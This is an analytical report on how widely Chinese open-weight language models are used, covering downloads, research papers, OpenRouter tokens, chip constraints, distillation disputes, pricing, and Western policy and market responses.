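*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. It used monthly figures from the site for the leading developers up to July 2025, and daily totals that Lambert and Brand recorded for each model from then on. They sorted models by where their developers are headquartered and filtered implausible spikes out of the older data.

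Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. But Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 942 million of the Chinese total, or 82%. All other Chinese models, including those from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, have about 208 million combined, far fewer than the American total.

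Qwen leads mostly because of its small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had about as many downloads as Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Models of that size run on an ordinary computer, and developers like to adapt them. Qwen was the base for 69% of new adapted models that month.

Lambert and Brand also compare each model's downloads with a target for its size and age. Among large models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 fell short of theirs.

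Download counts don't show how many people use a model. Automated software tests can download the same small model thousands of times, which inflates Qwen's total in particular. A cloud company can also serve a million people from one copy of DeepSeek's weights, which counts as a single download. The figures exclude closed models and downloads from ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site.

### Model choice in scientific papers

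Scientists usually name the models they use, so their papers can be used to check the download figures. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles for model names. Dunivin then used trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model in the research from those that only mentioned one, and to remove statements about using AI to write or edit the text. That left about 157,000 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

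Researchers' preferences are clearest in papers that use a single model family, because those researchers had to choose one. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of these papers used an open-weight family. Chinese families made up 60.5% of that use, or about 27% of all single-family papers, compared with 44.2% for OpenAI's GPT family alone.

| Family | Share of single-family papers | Share of papers using several families |
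|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (Meta) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 0.1% | 4.8% |

Much of this use comes from China. After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin estimates that among papers that used a single model family, 37.1% of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Scientists elsewhere were about twice as likely to choose another open-weight family.

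Papers take months to write and publish, so these figures mostly reflect models from 2025 or earlier and would not show any effect of Kimi K3. They also provide little evidence about businesses, which rarely publish which model they chose or why.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's figures measure actual use. In Lambert and Brand's data on the ten most-used open models each month, Chinese developers' share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. DeepSeek had 31.1% that month and Xiaomi 27.2%. Meta's share fell from 37.4% to zero within a year.

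Those figures exclude closed models. In the full ranking for mid-July 2026, Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu made six of the ten most-used models, including the top five, according to Gordon (2026) in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*. In one week that month, Chinese models processed 57% of the tokens that American companies used on the service.

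OpenRouter is a small part of the market, though, and it attracts developers who compare prices and switch easily. A bank that uses Claude or GPT normally buys it directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, or through its usual cloud provider, and OpenRouter doesn't count that usage. Free trials such as Zhipu's Ox Alpha also distort the ranking.

Token counts are also a poor measure of revenue. At July prices, $50 bought one million output tokens from Fable 5 or nearly 60 million from DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so Chinese developers can lead on OpenRouter while OpenAI and Anthropic earn many times their revenue. Taboga adds that use of closed models kept growing in the 18 months after DeepSeek R1, so much of the new use of Chinese models was probably additional rather than taken from American labs.

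### Which company attracts which users

Alibaba leads in downloads and scientific papers but had no model in OpenRouter's top ten in mid-July. People who download a small Qwen model usually run it themselves, so OpenRouter's figures don't include those tokens. Airbnb is Qwen's best-known Western user. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that the company used Qwen for customer service. Airbnb later told *Fortune* that it used only a limited number of Chinese models, all of them open and accessed through approved providers in the United States, so Alibaba may earn nothing from Airbnb's use of Qwen.

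DeepSeek is strongest where people pay by the token. Its large, cheap models suit software that sends many requests, but few labs or small companies have the machines to run them. That would explain why DeepSeek led the open models on OpenRouter in January but appears in only 3% of papers that use a single model family.

Moonshot's and Zhipu's work on agents has attracted programmers to their models. Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi. The delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for "lower-level work" in coding, and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM. Gordon takes these examples from the companies' own statements, which don't show how much they still use American models, though DoorDash's wording suggests it uses them for harder tasks. Congress is investigating Airbnb's and Cursor's use of Chinese models, which may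 make other American companies less willing to talk about theirs.

ByteDance barely appears in these measures because its main models are closed and customers use them through its own cloud and apps. Yet far more people probably use Doubao than have ever downloaded a model from Hugging Face.

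## Whether the variety of developers is a competitive advantage

Estimates of how many months Chinese models are behind American ones usually compare the best model on each side and leave out how many companies can build a good one. Gul argues that the number of such companies matters a great deal. On this view, perhaps no Chinese company will ever beat OpenAI or Anthropic at everything, but many could each beat them at something, as ByteDance has in video.

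Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, puts more weight on openness. Together, the two make an argument with roughly these steps:

1. China has many capable developers with different strengths, so it would stay near the frontier even if some of them failed.
2. They publish models and methods, so each can build on the others' work.
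3. Their models are cheap and easy to adapt, so they spread abroad.
4. That spread brings income and influence over technical standards.
5. China can therefore compete without one company that beats the leading American labs.

### Many developers, one main source of chips

China has lost some contenders without falling behind. 01.AI and Baichuan gave up on frontier general models, but other Chinese companies have since released much stronger ones. Competitors also come from unlikely places, such as the food-delivery company Meituan. Gul reports that its LongCat 2.0 was among OpenRouter's three most-used models by the end of June 2026, the month of its release.

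The developers' strengths differ less than Gul suggests. Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba have models of nearly equal general ability outside video, and they compete for many of the same programmers. This overlap makes China more resilient, because a customer who loses access to one model can switch to another. It also means several companies are using scarce chips to build very similar models. The United States isn't especially fragile either, since two frontier labs would remain if one failed.

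Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI-related capital investment in 2025, while China's major cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. Bank of America's estimate for China was much higher, at $98 billion, perhaps partly because the Chinese companies Luong names don't include ByteDance. Even $98 billion, divided evenly among the ten Chinese labs that Tech Buzz China counted at the frontier, would be less than $10 billion each, while the four American companies averaged nearly $90 billion. The actual split in China is uneven, and much of this money pays for machines that serve customers instead of training models.

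The largest training runs show a similar gap. According to Luong's figures for 2025, xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, roughly 33 times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

Bloomberg Intelligence expected Chinese capital spending to stay flat in 2026, a forecast that now looks too low. Alibaba's spending rose 60% to 50.5 billion yuan (about $7.6 billion) in the July–September quarter, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). At that rate, Alibaba alone would spend about $30 billion a year.

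Extra money helps less if a company can't get the chips. American export controls already kept Nvidia's most powerful chips out of China, so some Chinese companies rented them in data centres abroad. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this with a rule that restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

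Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect when it could train its next models. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had estimated that chips rented abroad could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. Nvidia has also stopped shipping the H200, a less advanced chip that the American government had allowed it to sell to some Chinese customers.

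This shared dependence is the best objection to Gul's claim that China has no single point of failure. A bad decision at Moonshot does little harm to Zhipu, but one American rule can slow both. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* may exaggerate the effect, because companies keep the chips they already have in China and can try to replace the rest with Chinese ones.

Some developers have already trained models on Chinese chips. Gul reports that Meituan used no Nvidia hardware for LongCat 2.0, and Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. These models show that such training is possible, but not how much extra time and money it took. GLM-Image is also far smaller than Zhipu's flagship language models. DeepSeek tried to train on Huawei chips in 2025 but went back to Nvidia's.

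According to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026), Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used to train Kimi K3. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

Having many developers could help China switch to its own chips. One company can risk training on unproven hardware while others stay with Nvidia, and they can follow if it works.

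### What the developers learn from one another

Chinese developers reuse each other's weights and published methods. DeepSeek trained a small Qwen model on R1's outputs and said the result could outperform OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance turned another Qwen model into a video-description model that was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025, according to Luong. More recently, Moonshot and Zhipu have built DeepSeek's methods into their own models.

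American companies can use the same weights and papers, however, including DeepSeek's, and the leading American labs publish less in return. Open release is therefore more likely to narrow the gaps between Chinese developers than their gap with OpenAI. It may still help Chinese developers more than it helps American labs, because a company with few chips gains more from not having to repeat someone else's experiments.

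The stricter licences of 2026 pose a limited threat to this exchange. They mainly affect large companies that sell competing services, and a licence on the weights doesn't stop anyone from copying a method described in a technical report. Closed flagship models are a bigger problem, especially if a company also stops explaining how it built them. Alibaba moved in that direction in 2026, and if DeepSeek and Moonshot did the same, each company would have to repeat much more of the others' work.

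### How much depends on distillation

American labs say that Chinese developers also learn from them without permission, through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that labs use it to make smaller versions of their own models. But Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of covertly distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

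Google and OpenAI made similar accusations against Chinese companies the same month (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). In June, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab of holding 28.8 million conversations with Claude in about six weeks (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). American agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September, and OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation later that month (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

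The dispute was sharpest over Kimi K3. In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology by distilling models including Anthropic's Fable 5. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several AI experts called the accusation political and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July.

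Xian's joke is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out a smaller role for Fable 5. eWeek's account implies that the model was available before restrictions on it began on 12 June, about five weeks before K3's launch, and a developer can add new examples late in training. Anthropic's February accusation concerned earlier Claude models.

Chinese commentators question Anthropic's motive for accusing Alibaba. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, called the accusation a "kick away the ladder" tactic, according to the state-run Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Anthropic has an interest in weakening cheaper competitors, but that doesn't make its account figures wrong.

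Even if all the figures are right, they don't show how much distillation helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Taboga writes that Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of the February exchanges to Moonshot. If each contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 6.8 billion, less than 0.05% of the 15 trillion tokens on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5. That is far too little to replace general training, but it could be valuable for teaching a model to write code or use tools.

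Copying also has limits on long tasks. A model trained to imitate a stronger one learns from the stronger model's actions but gets little practice recovering from its own mistakes. Taboga gives the chance of at least one departure from the stronger model's path as 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, where ε is the chance at each step and T is the number of steps. If the chance is 1% per step, it rises to about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. American labs can also hide their models' detailed reasoning, which would be the most useful part to copy.

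A developer can get around the first limit by training a model on copied examples and then letting it practise through reinforcement learning. Moonshot and Zhipu both have large systems for this, so their strength in agents probably owes a good deal to their own work, whatever they took from Claude.

If distillation matters, several Chinese developers depend on the same American models and are less independent than they look. They could also find it easier to stay close behind those models than to overtake them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic made Claude's reasoning harder to extract by restricting changes to conversation history. Slower progress in Chinese models after that would have been useful evidence that distillation matters, but the November chip rule could now also explain it.

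### Use abroad, income and standards

Low prices helped Chinese models spread. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 cost about $1.20 per million tokens, averaged over input and output, compared with $4.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Luong notes that the two models had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. The price gap has since narrowed because Chinese developers have raised prices while OpenAI has cut some of its own.

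Chinese developers' income has not kept up with the use of their models. Chinese models lead in usage on OpenRouter, but OpenAI and Anthropic earn many times as much as Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot combined. This considerably weakens the argument that variety is a competitive advantage, because developers need money for the additional chips that the next generation of models requires. The start-ups in particular need investors to keep believing that the income will come.

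Luong worries that American companies could lose the ability to set technical standards. Chinese developers have influenced how others design models. DeepSeek made very large mixture-of-experts designs popular among open models, though it did not invent the technique. American companies have had more influence on how software connects to models, which shows that a company with closed models can still set standards. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, which Moonshot used when it trained K2 to handle tools, and many Chinese developers accept requests in OpenAI's API format so that customers can switch easily.

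Luong's "two loops" are a way for China to benefit even if its labs earn little. In the digital loop, developers adapt open models and share the results. In the physical loop, factories and robots use small models, and the data from that use improves the models. Small models don't need the most advanced chips, so American export controls would do little to stop this.

The physical loop is plausible but hard to connect to the competition between AI labs. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut repair rates by 20% and saved more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year. The factory's data doesn't automatically reach Alibaba or DeepSeek, though. Luong also cites a 2025 article in which Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". Cheap open models might therefore help Chinese manufacturers more than the companies that train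 the models.

### How Western governments and companies have responded

The American government considered restricting Chinese models well before K3. By June 2026 a panel of agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). After K3 launched in July, some officials revived the idea of a ban.

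Supporters of restrictions on Chinese models point to cybersecurity, the exposure of sensitive data and dependence on companies that must obey the Chinese government. Opponents say a ban would stifle innovation and encourage monopolies, and it would be very hard to enforce because the weights can be downloaded (Uko, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*). *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary, adds that developers elsewhere would keep using the models, which would put American researchers at a disadvantage. In late July, Nvidia and most American AI labs signed an open letter about the drawbacks of restrictions, even though a ban would remove some of the labs' cheapest competitors.

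Companies that run the weights on their own machines send no data to China, so the security argument is weaker for them, though they still have to check the model for security weaknesses. Taboga therefore suggests separate rules for remote services and locally run weights, and for ordinary and sensitive work.

Officials also discussed procurement limits, security warnings and the Entity List as alternatives to a ban. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes a listing as effectively blocking unlicensed American access to a company's technology. But Zhipu's listing hasn't stopped American companies from using its models.

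By mid-October the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models or put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill to keep federal agencies from buying or using AI from countries such as China, had not passed Congress by August. Australia had banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech Republic adopted a similar restriction that July. The strongest American measure so far is therefore the chip rule, which affects how Chinese companies build models but leaves Americans free to use them.

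American companies have also released open models. OpenAI published GPT-OSS in August 2025, Google offers its small Gemma models, and Nvidia has released its Nemotron family, in some cases with training data and recipes. Nvidia has the simplest reason to do this, since it sells chips and anyone who runs a free model needs them. OpenAI and Google keep their flagship models closed, so their open models compete more with small Qwen models than with K3.

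At the top of the market, American labs have competed through new models and lower prices. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days of K3 and overtook it on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI sharply cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna in August and priced GPT-6 Astra below K3. OpenAI might have cut prices anyway as its costs fell, so Chinese competition may explain only part of the change.

### What investors made of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

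Taboga compares how financial markets moved after the releases of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. The study measures the change in closing prices from the first to the last day of a short period around each event. The R1 period, 24–27 January, starts several days after the release because investors reacted late. The K3 period is 15–17 July.

| | After R1 | After K3 |
|---|---|---|
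| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | Not listed | −35.1% |

The broad American indices fell by almost the same amount after R1 and K3, but different companies took the largest losses. According to Taboga, R1 made investors doubt how many chips AI would need, because DeepSeek reported very low training costs. K3 was priced much closer to American models and didn't raise that doubt. It mainly added a strong competitor, which was worst for companies that sold similar models and little else. Alibaba and Tencent had other businesses to protect them.

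The figures don't prove that the releases caused the losses. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July investors were also reassessing chip companies and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Zhipu and MiniMax were not yet listed when R1 came out, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have hurt them as much. The fear about chip demand proved wrong, as Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

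Despite these doubts, the July losses suggest that variety has a drawback Gul underrates. A new Chinese model can take customers from other Chinese developers as easily as from American ones. China as a whole may gain from that competition while individual companies earn too little to keep up.

### Which Western businesses are most exposed

Alibaba's small open models are the biggest threat to Western companies that make similar ones, especially Meta and France's Mistral. Meta can tolerate losing developers because it earns its money from advertising, but Mistral relies on selling models. The threat is weaker among customers who want a finished service and have no engineers to run a model themselves.

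DeepSeek puts the most pressure on the cheaper models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell for high-volume work. Taboga cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Customers like Lindy can switch back if an American lab cuts its prices.

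Moonshot and Zhipu compete most directly with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They are a weaker threat when one mistake can ruin the result, as in preparing a tax return, or when they don't have enough machines to serve everyone who wants to subscribe.

In video, ByteDance, Kuaishou and MiniMax are a greater threat to specialist companies such as Runway than to Google, because Google has many other sources of income. Copyright disputes, which have already limited access to Seedance and H3, give the American companies some protection at home.

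Chinese developers of every type have trouble winning banks, hospitals and governments as customers, because these buyers want a supplier they can hold responsible for errors and data leaks. An American cloud company can solve much of that problem by hosting the open weights of a model such as Kimi and signing the contract itself. OpenAI or Anthropic would then lose a sale, while Microsoft or Amazon could earn most of the money. But Microsoft and Amazon would gain less from such a sale than a cloud company with no stake in either lab, because Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.
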